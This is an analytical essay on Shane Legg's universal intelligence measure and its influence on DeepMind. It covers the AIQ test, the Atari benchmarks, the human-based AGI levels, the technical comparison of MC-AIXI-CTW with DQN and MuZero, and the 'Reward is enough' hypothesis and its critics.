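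Universal AI gave Legg a reason to think that reward was enough to define the problem. The practical methods came from Richard Sutton's school of reinforcement learning, which had spent decades on how to learn from reward efficiently. Sutton and Andrew Barto had written the field's standard textbook, which Legg recommended to a reader of his blog in 2009. David Silver, who had studied with Hassabis at Cambridge and worked at Elixir, had just finished a doctorate under Sutton in Canada, where he applied reinforcement learning to Go. Silver also co-wrote the MC-AIXI paper with four others, so the two traditions already overlapped by 2010.

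An agent that receives only raw images has to work out for itself what objects are in them. There is little in universal AI about how to do this. In theory, AIXI needs no separate method for seeing because it considers every program that could have produced its observations, but no real machine can consider them all.

Hassabis had made the problem central to his research. He told The Kurzweil Library that machine learning had no good way to get from perception to abstract ideas, such as what a city is. He admired an image-recognition system that Tomaso Poggio had built at MIT, modelled on the brain's visual system. Legg was looking to the neural networks of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. This part of the goal therefore came from neuroscience and neural network research.

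Brain science was at the centre of Hassabis's plan, and in 2019 he still described DeepMind's origins as a blend of neuroscience and machine learning. Legg also looked to the brain for design ideas. Hassabis worked on the hippocampus, memory and imagination, while Legg had learned most from Dayan's field, the study of reward. They disagreed about how soon brain research would help with the harder problems. Hassabis hoped that brain scans and recordings from single cells would reveal how people form concepts, whereas Legg expected little help from research on the cortex for some years.

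Games were Hassabis's profession, and he knew why they suit a learning program. They are self-contained, they can run much faster than real life, and the score shows whether the player is improving. In O'Reilly's *Demis Hassabis*, a chapter of the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, he calls games "just our training domain" for algorithms meant for real problems. Legg's talk of October 2009 had also included games, but for a slightly different purpose, which was to show that one program with no prepared strategy could learn many of them. Hassabis would surely have used games without Legg. One would expect a believer in universal AI to demand that the same program learn many games, though anybody who wanted general intelligence might have demanded it too.

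The earliest evidence of concern about safety comes from Legg and from the people around the Singularity Institute. Legg ended both his thesis and his Birkbeck talk with the dangers of general intelligence, and the institute supported him with a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars after his doctorate. Hassabis did not mention safety in the published version of his August 2010 interview.

The LessWrong reviewer quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single project offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working in seclusion, as in the Manhattan Project and *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy genius trains on a space station to save humanity. Metz and colleagues write that all three founders thought their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world, which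 is very close to Legg's 2008 argument. Suleyman spoke more modestly of reducing the downsides of a technology with huge benefits. The founders later made safety a condition of the sale to Google.

### Would Hassabis have pursued AGI without Legg?

Hassabis would probably have made general intelligence a company's goal without Legg. He had talked about a Go program in 1997, had tried to simulate a whole society in a computer game, and had spent four years on a doctorate that he described as preparation for AGI. When he explained his plan in August 2010, he didn't mention Legg or universal AI. Legg may not have been the obvious partner, either. The Millicosm reviewer suggests that Hassabis turned to Legg partly because Silver was still worn out from Elixir, and Silver could have brought reinforcement learning to the company without Legg's help.

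The opposing argument is that Hassabis had an ambition and a method, but Legg had a definition of what they were trying to build and a reason to start at once. A definition helps a laboratory decide what counts as progress. Hassabis's questions about memory and concepts were good research questions, but answering any of them would not have shown that a machine was generally intelligent. Legg's measure at least defined what evidence would show it. We can't tell from the founding documents how far DeepMind relied on the measure afterwards.

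As for urgency, Legg expected human-level AGI in the 2020s, while the only date in Hassabis's interview is his estimate that copying the brain would take 50 years or more. Hassabis says he spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, so he began in about the summer of 2009, the year he met Legg. This timing is only weak evidence that Legg turned a long-term ambition into a company, because Hassabis also finished his doctorate in 2009 and had to decide what to do next.

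Legg's most definite contribution was to put Hassabis in touch with Yudkowsky, who then introduced Hassabis to Thiel, according to the Millicosm reviewer. Hodson reports that Hassabis had been trying for a year to get invited to the summit, so he might have reached Thiel another way. But if Mallaby is right that no other investor would have backed the company, Legg's introduction mattered as much in 2010 as anything in his thesis. Without Legg, Hassabis would probably still have worked on AGI, but he might have had to do it at a university or wait several years for funding.

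## Did DeepMind test its programs with the universal intelligence measure?

Legg built a practical version of his measure during DeepMind's first year and tried it on six fairly simple agents. None was a DeepMind product, and the company does not appear to have published a score on this test for any of its well-known programs. It tested those on Atari games instead, and later began comparing its systems with people. These tests kept Legg's insistence on breadth but dropped the weighting by simplicity and the independence from human standards.

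### An intelligence test made of random programs

In September 2011, Legg and Veness published *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which describes a test they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Legg listed DeepMind as his affiliation, while Joel Veness, who had worked on MC-AIXI, was still at the University of Alberta.

The universal intelligence measure adds up an agent's rewards over infinitely many environments, with weights that no program can calculate. Random sampling gets round both problems. If someone writes a program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, any particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Short programs therefore come up more often, roughly as Legg's weights require, and nobody has to work out the weights. The estimated score is a plain average:

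$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of programs drawn, $p_i$ is one of them, and $\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward agent $\pi$ collects in a single trial with that program as its environment.

In this version, every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, whereas the original formula uses only the shortest program. The change saves a great deal of computation by avoiding the search for the shortest program. For the C-test, Hernández-Orallo's earlier test of letter sequences, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

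Legg and Veness used BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller. Its eight symbols move left or right along a tape, add or subtract one, read, write, and start or end a loop. They added a ninth that writes a random value, so that environments could involve chance. Each round of the test then has four steps:

1. The test puts the agent's recent actions on the program's input tape.
2. It runs the program for at most 1,000 steps.
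3. It takes the first symbol that the program writes as the reward, rescaled to lie between −100 and +100, and the next as the observation.
4. The agent receives both and chooses its next action.

Suppose a program reads the agent's latest action and writes it out twice. If the possible symbols are 0 to 4, an agent earns the full 100 points a round by always choosing 4. An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether the rewards are reversed. If they are, the agent should always choose 0. Both versions are equally likely, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

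Some random programs never stop, so the test throws out any program that exceeds the step limit, which about one in ten did. There is also no practical way to check that a random program keeps total reward within the original measure's limit, so Legg and Veness allowed any reward within the fixed range and gave every trial a set number of rounds, without discounting.

### What the ranking showed

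The simplest agent, Random, acts at random. Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Q(0) and Q(λ) are two versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each action in each situation. HLQ(λ) is similar but sets its own learning rate, using the rule that Hutter and Legg had developed. MC-AIXI, the approximation of AIXI, learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan.

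Legg and Veness drew 10,000 programs for each test, except with MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run. Since every score lies between −100 and +100, the average of 10,000 scores is usually within two points of the true value, even if the scores vary as widely as possible. They reduced the error further by drawing more programs from the kinds on which results varied most, then correcting for this in the average.

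In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest: Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI. Legg and Veness had expected this order, which is close to the ranking Legg had defended without proof in his thesis. In shorter trials every learning agent did worse. MC-AIXI fell from first place while the others kept their relative order, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn.

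They also varied MC-AIXI's two main settings in trials of 50,000 rounds. More planning always raised the score. A longer memory stopped helping at a depth of about eight, though the margin of error was too wide to be sure. This seems the most useful result for a laboratory because it suggests which part of an agent should get more computing power.

The ranking is weaker evidence, because Legg and Veness judged the test by whether it put the agents in the expected order. The agreement shows that the formula can be made to work but reveals little about the agents. Legg and Veness acknowledged that no experiment could prove a test of intelligence correct. Hibbard's proof that a badly chosen reference machine can ruin the measure also worried them. BF was the first machine they had tried, and its sensible results gave them some hope. Changing the number of symbols, or swapping the order of reward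 and observation, made no real difference to those results. But these are small changes to one language, and a quite different machine might still have produced another ranking.

It is also unclear what a high AIQ would mean. In a sample of 200,000 usable programs, almost 40% were ten symbols long or less. Legg and Veness found the very shortest environments rather dull and many of those with about 30 symbols incomprehensible. In a related test by other researchers, people did no better than simple Q-learning in tiny worlds with random connections. Legg and Veness suspected that such patterns suit algorithms. If so, removing every human bias from a test can also remove much of what distinguishes a person from a simple algorithm like Q-learning.

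They also discussed using a complex reference machine that resembled the real world. It might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, and ideally each challenge would be as common in the test as in life. They thought this would be far harder to build, so they started with BF.

### From random programs to Atari

In his 2011 interview, Kruel asked Legg for a milestone after which human-level machine intelligence would be at most five years away. Legg said we would be getting close when a machine could learn "a really wide range of games" from a stream of raw perceptions and "transfer understanding across games". Unlike BF programs, such games were already available in large numbers.

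*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned several dozen games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, into a test. Veness was again one of the four authors, three of whom were at the University of Alberta. Their software imitates the console. An agent sees a screen of 160 by 210 pixels, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and receives the change in the game's score as its reward. Each game is therefore an environment in Legg's sense. But an Atari agent must interpret 33,600 pixels, whereas an observation in the main AIQ tests was one of five symbols.

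Bellemare and colleagues wanted environments that were varied, interesting, and made by somebody else. The last condition matters because researchers who write their own tests may favour the methods they already have. They started with the 381 Atari games listed on Wikipedia and kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page, could be played alone and worked in the software, leaving out prototypes and adult games. They drew 50 of these at random, tuned their agents on five other games, and used the 50 only for the final test. This separate test would reveal whether an agent had been tuned to suit only a few games. One of their methods, DISCO, did reasonably well on the five training games but much worse on the rest.

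Game scores use different scales, so they can't simply be added up. Bellemare and colleagues converted each score $s_g$ on a game $g$ to

$$z_g = \frac{s_g - \text{low}_g}{\text{high}_g - \text{low}_g},$$

where the low and high marks come from a set of reference players. They then took the average or median over all games. This finite list of games, each counting equally, takes the place of Legg's infinite weighted sum.

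Each of the 50 games directly counts for one fiftieth of the result in the Arcade Learning Environment, but for far less in the universal measure. A typical Atari cartridge holds at least two kilobytes, or 16,384 bits. If a game can't be described more briefly than that, its universal weight is about $2^{-16384}$, a decimal that starts with nearly 5,000 zeros. Even if the game could be compressed to a tenth of its size, the decimal would start with almost 500 zeros. An agent could therefore master all 50 games and gain almost nothing from them directly in its universal score. It would probably also do well in many simpler environments, which would raise its score.

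Bellemare and colleagues compared their approach with AIQ. They called tests of that kind general and "conceptually clean", but said the main difficulty was specifying interesting environments. They thought these tests needed much more work to become as practical as a large set of games designed for people. Veness, one of those colleagues, had co-written the AIQ paper less than a year earlier.

### How good is a human player?

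Bellemare and colleagues also gave results for a person who had never played Atari games. The table compares this person with an agent that acts at random and with BASS, their most successful learning method overall.

| Game | Random | BASS | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 860 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 665 | 156 |
| Boxing | −1 | 16 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 6,459 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 0 | 2,069 | 820 |

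BASS, which used only simple features such as the positions of coloured blocks, beat the beginner in all five games. But in another game, Venture, none of the learning agents came close to a human score, and Montezuma's Revenge seemed to need far more planning than they could do.

DeepMind made Atari games famous as an AI test with its deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned from the screen and the score. Its 2013 paper covered seven games, and the program beat an expert human player in three of them. The 2015 paper in *Nature*, which Legg, Veness and Marc Bellemare co-wrote with others, extended this to 49 games with the same design and settings for all of them. DQN reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score in 29 of them. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the human benchmark in all 57 games of what had become the standard set.

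These results are impressive, but "human level" depends on which human is used for comparison. In Seaquest, the beginner of 2012 averaged 156 points, while the expert in DeepMind's 2013 paper scored about 28,000. The conditions also differed, and the beginner's games ended after five minutes. Even so, a program that scored 2,000 points could be called far above human level or far below it. Bellemare and colleagues had warned about using human scores, because people don't always play for points and they bring knowledge from outside the game.

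Comparing programs was also difficult. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers had come to use the same games in different ways. Veness, who had moved to DeepMind, also co-authored this paper.

AIQ and the Atari tests also treat learning differently. AIQ counts an agent's reward from the first round, so early mistakes lower a slow learner's score. Bellemare and colleagues gave an agent 5,000 practice games, then switched off its learning and measured its average score over 500 more. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of experience to pass the human benchmark on every game, which is about 42 years of continuous play at the console's normal 60 frames a second. It might score much lower on a test that counted reward from the start.

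Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AIXI and today's language models. AIXI is a learning method, so they say one should compare it with a model's design and training procedure, scored over a whole lifetime of learning, and not with the finished model. To compare it with the finished model, one should first give AIXI the same training data.

The Atari programs met only half of Legg's milestone. They learned a wide range of games from raw input, but DeepMind trained a new copy of DQN or Agent57 for each game, and nothing learned in one carried over to the next. It would therefore be unfair to read Legg's answer to Kruel as predicting human-level AI within five years of either program.

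### Why Legg turned to people as the standard

In 2023, Legg explained to Patel why he had changed his mind. He still thought his thesis had clarified what intelligence is, but the choice of reference machine remained unresolved. Since someone has to choose, he thought the most natural choice was one meaningful to people, "human intelligence in a human-like environment".

Legg gave several reasons. We know human intelligence is possible, because it exists, and powerful, because it has changed the world. A machine that matched it could do the cognitive work people are paid for, so its arrival would transform the economy. It would also matter philosophically and historically. He also mentioned that the original measure can't be computed, though he had known this from the start.

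He described the move as setting the reference machine to emphasise environments like ours. This is close to the realistic machine that he and Veness had considered in 2011, so he had not simply dropped his theory. But the move does give up one of the theory's main attractions, its independence from human standards. In 2011 he had listed this among the measure's advantages over the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person.

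In practice DeepMind also stopped weighting tasks by simplicity. Legg's reasons don't strictly require this, because one could still give simpler human tasks more weight. Genewein and colleagues suggest something similar, keeping the formal measure but either restricting it to tasks of current and future human interest or giving those tasks more weight. They note that a hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

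### Levels of AGI

In November 2023, Legg and other DeepMind researchers, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, published *Levels of AGI*. The framework sorts systems by performance and by generality. The performance levels are:

| Level | Name | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
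| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a narrow version and a general one. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the classification, which lists Deep Blue and AlphaGo as virtuoso narrow systems and virtuoso AGI as not yet achieved. Under Legg's old formula, Deep Blue scored below a program that could only predict rows of zeros or ones. The new scheme avoids that odd comparison by rating skill and breadth separately, but it can't be used to determine whether a brilliant specialist is more intelligent than a mediocre generalist.

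A human standard also has a free parameter, the choice of humans. *Levels of AGI* uses skilled adults. Genewein and colleagues use today's median person for AGI, and add that better tools and education keep raising what people can do. In the extreme case, humans could reach any level by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. They therefore set a fixed standard for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology.

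The choice of the group of people is probably less damaging than the choice of a reference machine. Leike and Hutter showed that a bad reference machine can make an agent that does nothing look almost perfectly intelligent. Changing the group of people can't do that, though it moves the threshold up or down and can change which tasks look hard.

### Ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), with Legg as the last author, proposed a more detailed test. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

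Testers would give a system many tasks for each faculty, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would then calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten numbers. If a system beat 90% of people on memory and 30% on attention, the average of 60% would look quite good, but the profile would show that the system is below the human median on attention. The authors would expect such a system to struggle with some real tasks.

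This requires more breadth than Legg's original formula, in which a very high reward in one simple environment can make up for failure in many others. It also doesn't produce the single number on a continuous scale that he wanted.

Two other ideas from the thesis reappear. Burnell and colleagues test what a system can accomplish and ignore how it does so, as Legg and Hutter did. They also want the tasks kept private and checked by an independent party, which makes it harder to build a system just to pass the test. Legg had been concerned about this weakness in fixed tests. However, Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willingly it takes risks, whereas the universal measure combined the two.

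In March 2026 this was still a plan, and the profiles in the paper were of invented systems. Burnell and colleagues said that existing tests had large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The gap in learning is surprising for Legg's company, since his measure was above all a test of how well an agent learns in an unfamiliar environment. Legg had described part of this gap in his interview with Patel. He said that language models lacked anything like human episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name once and remember it the next day, and that the usual tests didn't measure it.

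### Measuring progress in late 2026

By October 2026 Google was also tracking its models with an internal capability index. Decrypt reported that month, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that the index had risen at a steady rate. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development. The index helped to assess the speed of progress, not whether any one system was generally intelligent.

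A test from November 2026 comes closer to Legg's idea of how to recognise AGI, which was to let people look for ordinary tasks that a machine can't do. The test, *Humanity's First Exam*, checks whether models answer simple questions consistently when the questions are repeated or slightly changed. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) attributes it to Google DeepMind. Kelly and colleagues created the test starting from questions that are easy for people but that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time.

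Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from visual perception. A question about a photograph may be trivial for a person, but the program needed to produce the photograph is usually very long. Legg's formula would give such a question almost no weight, so a system could fail it repeatedly with little effect on its universal intelligence.

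## Did DeepMind's main systems follow the design of universal agents?

DeepMind's best-known systems mostly did not follow the design of universal agents. Each shares one or two parts with AIXI, but none considers all computable environments, and their designers credit other research. MuZero, a 2019 program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, comes closest. A program based directly on AIXI already existed when DeepMind began, and three of the five people who wrote it later worked at the company.

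### MC-AIXI-CTW, an AIXI small enough to run

No computer can run AIXI's average over all environments or its search through all futures. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced both with methods that ran on an ordinary workstation. Hutter and David Silver were among the co-authors, and the final version appeared in a journal in 2011.

The predictor, context tree weighting (CTW), treats the agent's whole history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the last few bits. A tree specifies how far back to look. One tree in the paper has three branches, for histories ending in 1, 10 and 00, and each branch has its own probability that the next bit is 1. The program estimates these probabilities by counting the bits that followed each ending. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones on a branch, the estimate is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, which is 0.7 for three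 ones and one zero.

The program averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, because the right tree isn't known in advance. A tree that takes $\Gamma$ bits to describe starts with a weight of $2^{-\Gamma}$. If the maximum depth is three, the tree with three branches takes five bits and starts at 1/32, while a tree that doesn't use the past takes one bit and starts at 1/2. This is a small version of the universal prior, with trees in place of programs, which makes the description lengths easy to calculate.

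There are 458,330 possible trees with a depth of up to five, and the agent used depths of up to 96. CTW gets the exact average without listing them. Each point $n$ in the largest tree stores

$$P_n = \tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(n) + \tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}.$$

The first term is the probability of the data if the tree stops at that point. The second is the probability if the tree splits into branches $n0$ and $n1$ based on the bit one step further back. A new bit changes only the points along one path, so even at a depth of 96 there are at most 97 numbers to update.

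The agent also has to choose actions. In the Pac-Man game described below, it had four actions and received 24 bits in return, which makes about 67 million combinations per round. Looking four rounds ahead would mean considering some $2\times10^{31}$ futures. The agent instead sampled 500 imagined futures per move, using its predictor to generate the responses. Within these samples it picked the action $a$ with the highest value of

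$$\frac{\hat V(a)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T_a}}.$$

The first term is the average total reward found so far after that action, scaled by the number of rounds left, $m$, and the range of possible rewards, $\alpha$ to $\beta$. The second is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and the constant $C$ sets its size. $T_a$ is the number of times the search has sampled this action, and $T$ is the number of times it has visited this point. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and with enough samples it finds the best plan under the agent's model.

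### What it learned, and why it did not scale

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems. They compared it with two earlier general learners on eight of them, and it matched or beat both every time.

In one of these, a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind another. The agent earns 10 points for opening the gold's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point and gives the correct position 85% of the time. After listening once, the agent would lose 6.5 points on average by opening the door that seems safe. If it listens twice and gets the same answer, it can be 97% sure and would gain about 6.7 points on average by opening that door. The agent had to learn all this from experience, and it came close to the best possible score.

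The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent couldn't see the maze. It received 16 bits of information about nearby walls, ghosts in direct view, the smell of food and whether a power pill was active. The agent learned not to run into walls, to look for food and to flee from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its play improved with more experience and more search.

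Veness and colleagues wrote that one of the agent's two main limitations was that short-memory trees can't describe most of the world well. They thought it unrealistic to expect this version to cope with real images or sound. In Pac-Man, a 96-bit memory covers fewer than four rounds of play. An Atari screen takes about 235,000 bits in the simplest encoding, so the same memory would cover 13 pixels. Even in three-card poker, the agent needed five million rounds to learn to play nearly perfectly.

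The second was exploration. AIXI explores whenever doing so would increase its expected total reward, but working this out requires planning far ahead. MC-AIXI-CTW could plan only a few rounds ahead, so its designers made it act at random much of the time. While learning Pac-Man, it was still choosing half its moves at random after about 69,000 rounds.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" showed that AIXI could inspire a working program, which had been in doubt. It also showed how much of AIXI's generality a small approximation loses. The program's context trees replace AIXI's class of all computable environments with a smaller class that leaves out almost everything a camera would record.

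### DeepMind's systems compared with AIXI

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what the agent's actions will lead to. The table compares AIXI's main parts with those of seven programs.

| System | Prior over hypotheses | World model | Planning | Reward | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | All computable environments, simpler ones weighted more | Learned | All futures | Maximises it | Any computable environment |
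| MC-AIXI-CTW | Short-memory trees, simpler ones weighted more | Learned | Sampled futures | Maximises it | Small problems, learned separately |
| Atari program (DQN) | None explicit | None | None | Game score, simplified | One method for many games |
| AlphaZero | None explicit | Rules supplied | Tree search | Win, draw or loss | One method for three board games |
| MuZero | None explicit | Learned | Tree search | Game score or result | One method for board games and Atari |
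| Gato | None explicit | No separate one | None | None in training | One network for about 600 tasks |
| AlphaFold | None explicit | None, as it doesn't act | None | None | Protein structures |
| Gemini | None explicit | At most implicit | Partly, through written reasoning | Added after training on data | One model for very many tasks |

AlphaFold is furthest from AIXI. It learned to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence by training on many thousands of structures that laboratories had determined. Its designers also built in knowledge about geometry and the evolution of related proteins, which a universal agent would have to learn for itself.

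Gato learned by imitation. DeepMind converted text, images and recordings of skilled play into one stream of symbols and trained a single network to continue it. Many of the recordings came from programs that had learned through reward, so reward shaped Gato's behaviour indirectly.

DQN, AlphaZero and MuZero learned from reward, and each method could be applied to different games, but it needed a newly trained network for each one. Gato and Gemini handle many tasks with one network, but learned them mainly from recorded data. In theory, AIXI's generality and its pursuit of reward both come from the same formula.

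### The Atari program has no world model

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced DQN. Its input is the last four screens, shrunk and converted to greyscale. For each joystick action $a$, it outputs an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward after taking that action in situation $s$. It takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from some random moves for exploration.

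When an action brings reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, training moves the old estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

This is close to the temporal difference learning in Legg's thesis, applied to actions. $\gamma$ is again the discount. Learning from consecutive screens in order is inefficient because they are so similar, so the program stores its last million experiences and trains on random samples of them.

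The book *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the step from raw pixels to joystick actions a major achievement, because earlier programs had relied on visual features chosen by people. MC-AIXI-CTW was weakest at this step.

Mnih and colleagues call DQN model-free, meaning that it never builds an estimate of the environment. It can't predict what would happen if it went left, but its estimates of future reward still show some foresight. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the estimated reward jumps when an enemy appears and peaks just before the torpedo hits. Compared with people, DQN did worst in games that required long-term strategy.

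To keep training stable across games, Mnih and colleagues turned every gain into +1 and every loss into −1, so DQN didn't maximise the exact score either. A bonus of 1,000 points counted the same as a single point, whereas AIXI would treat these as very different rewards.

Mnih and colleagues started from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s that combined a neural network with learning from reward. They named a 2005 method by their co-author Martin Riedmiller as perhaps the closest earlier work. They cited neither Hutter nor Legg. Veness co-wrote four of their references, but they used these for the Atari software, earlier results and the testing procedure. Christopher Watkins devised the basic algorithm, Q-learning, and analysed it with Peter Dayan, who later supervised Legg in London.

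DeepMind based its first famous program on Q-learning, although the AIXI approximation had beaten Q-learning, given enough time, in the test that Legg and Veness had published two years earlier. This was sensible because Q-learning could be combined with a neural network that handled images, and nobody knew how to do the same with AIXI's average over programs.

### MuZero looks like AIXI but has other ancestors

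AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A neural network guided its search through possible moves, but its programmers supplied the rules. The search used these rules to work out which moves were legal, what position each move led to and when the game was over.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model. MuZero has three parts:

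1. One part turns recent screens or board positions into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. Another takes a hidden state and an imagined action, then predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
3. The last takes a hidden state and predicts which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.

To choose a move, MuZero runs a tree search inside this model, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games. Training adjusts all three parts so that their predictions, up to five steps ahead, match the real rewards, the later results and the search's choices. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record for the average Atari score.

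MC-AIXI-CTW works in broadly the same way. Both programs learn a model from experience, use a tree search to sample futures from it, and take the action that looks best. They differ in three important ways.

MuZero's hidden state has to predict only rewards, values and good moves, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW is designed to predict every bit of its observations. If clouds drift across the screen without affecting the game, MuZero's model can leave them out, so planning takes much less computation. AIXI does not need this saving because it has unlimited computing power.

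MuZero also has a single model rather than a weighted set of alternatives. Its training slightly penalizes large network weights, which can be read as a mild preference for simpler models, but this is a standard technique unrelated to program length. Without alternatives to compare, MuZero can't directly calculate the value of taking an action to learn which model is right. It explores by adding randomness to its choices.

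The third difference is that AIXI's search branches on each action and each possible response from the environment, while MuZero's branches only on actions. MuZero's 2019 model predicts a single next state for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left modelling random environments for later work.

Planning mattered less in some games than one might expect from AIXI. In Go, longer searches kept improving MuZero's play, even when they were about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go. MuZero also played well with a single simulation, relying on what it had learned in training. Search was more useful during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, a version trained without search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

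The MuZero paper cites no work on AIXI or universal intelligence. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as a combination of AlphaZero's planning with model-free learning. They name value prediction networks, a 2017 design by Junhyuk Oh, Satinder Singh and Honglak Lee, as perhaps its closest forerunner. The only cited paper that Legg co-authored is about running DQN across many computers.

The strongest argument for some descent from AIXI is that Silver co-wrote the MC-AIXI paper and was one of MuZero's lead authors, so he certainly knew about the earlier design. But work on Go seems to have influenced MC-AIXI more than the reverse. Silver had been working on tree search for computer Go since at least 2007, and Veness and colleagues adapted a search method that had already succeeded in Go. The MC-AIXI and MuZero papers both cite the same 2006 work on that method by Levente Kocsis and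 Csaba Szepesvári, and the two programs look alike largely because they share this source.

### "Reward is enough"

In 2021 DeepMind researchers published a paper much closer to Legg's general outlook. *Reward is enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

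"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals. Nobody has to train these abilities one at a time, because the goal requires them all. Even an odd goal might lead to a wide range of abilities. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects could benefit from understanding tides, persuading people to help and setting up a company to collect them.

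The best real example in "Reward Is Enough" is Go. Earlier researchers studied openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero developed all these skills together, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a program that learns by trial and error would develop general intelligence in practice if the program were good enough and its environment rich enough. They call this a possible "complete pathway" to AGI.

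Legg had also reduced intelligence to reward, but his measure is general because it covers infinitely many environments. Silver and colleagues argue that a single environment is enough if it is as complex as the natural world. An animal encounters new trees, injuries, droughts and competitors during its life, so it must generalise to survive. Legg's formula would give almost no weight to such a complex environment.

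Silver and colleagues cite both Hutter's book and Legg and Hutter's paper, and explain how their view differs from each. They describe Hutter's framework as theoretical and incomputable, and reinforcement learning as a practical way to state the problem for a given environment. They also insist that a real agent has limited memory and must act while its environment keeps changing. When they define intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, they quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, although Legg's definition is almost the same. They seem to have known universal AI well and to have reached a similar position through Sutton's approach.

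### Is reward really enough?

The main hypothesis is hard to test because an agent that truly maximises reward will, almost by definition, show any ability that increases reward. AIXI illustrates this for an agent with unlimited computing power. It is harder to establish whether a program with limited resources can learn the ability from reward in a reasonable time. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee that it can, and they admit that their examples are far narrower than the natural world. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the claim so vague that it was almost meaningless, and complained that they had repeated it without specific evidence. His complaint is fair to the hypothesis, but somewhat less fair to the conjecture about learning, which someone could test by building such an agent.

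Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argued that reward can't explain knowledge, language, imitation and several other abilities. He traced the idea that it could to the economist's picture of people as pure maximisers and to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism by pointing out that a reinforcement learning agent can build and use memories and models, whereas behaviourists avoided talking about what goes on inside the mind.

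Other critics doubted that one number could represent everything an agent should want. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a 2022 response by Peter Vamplew and others, argued for several separate rewards. Silver and colleagues had claimed that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of aims, but someone has to choose the weights in advance.

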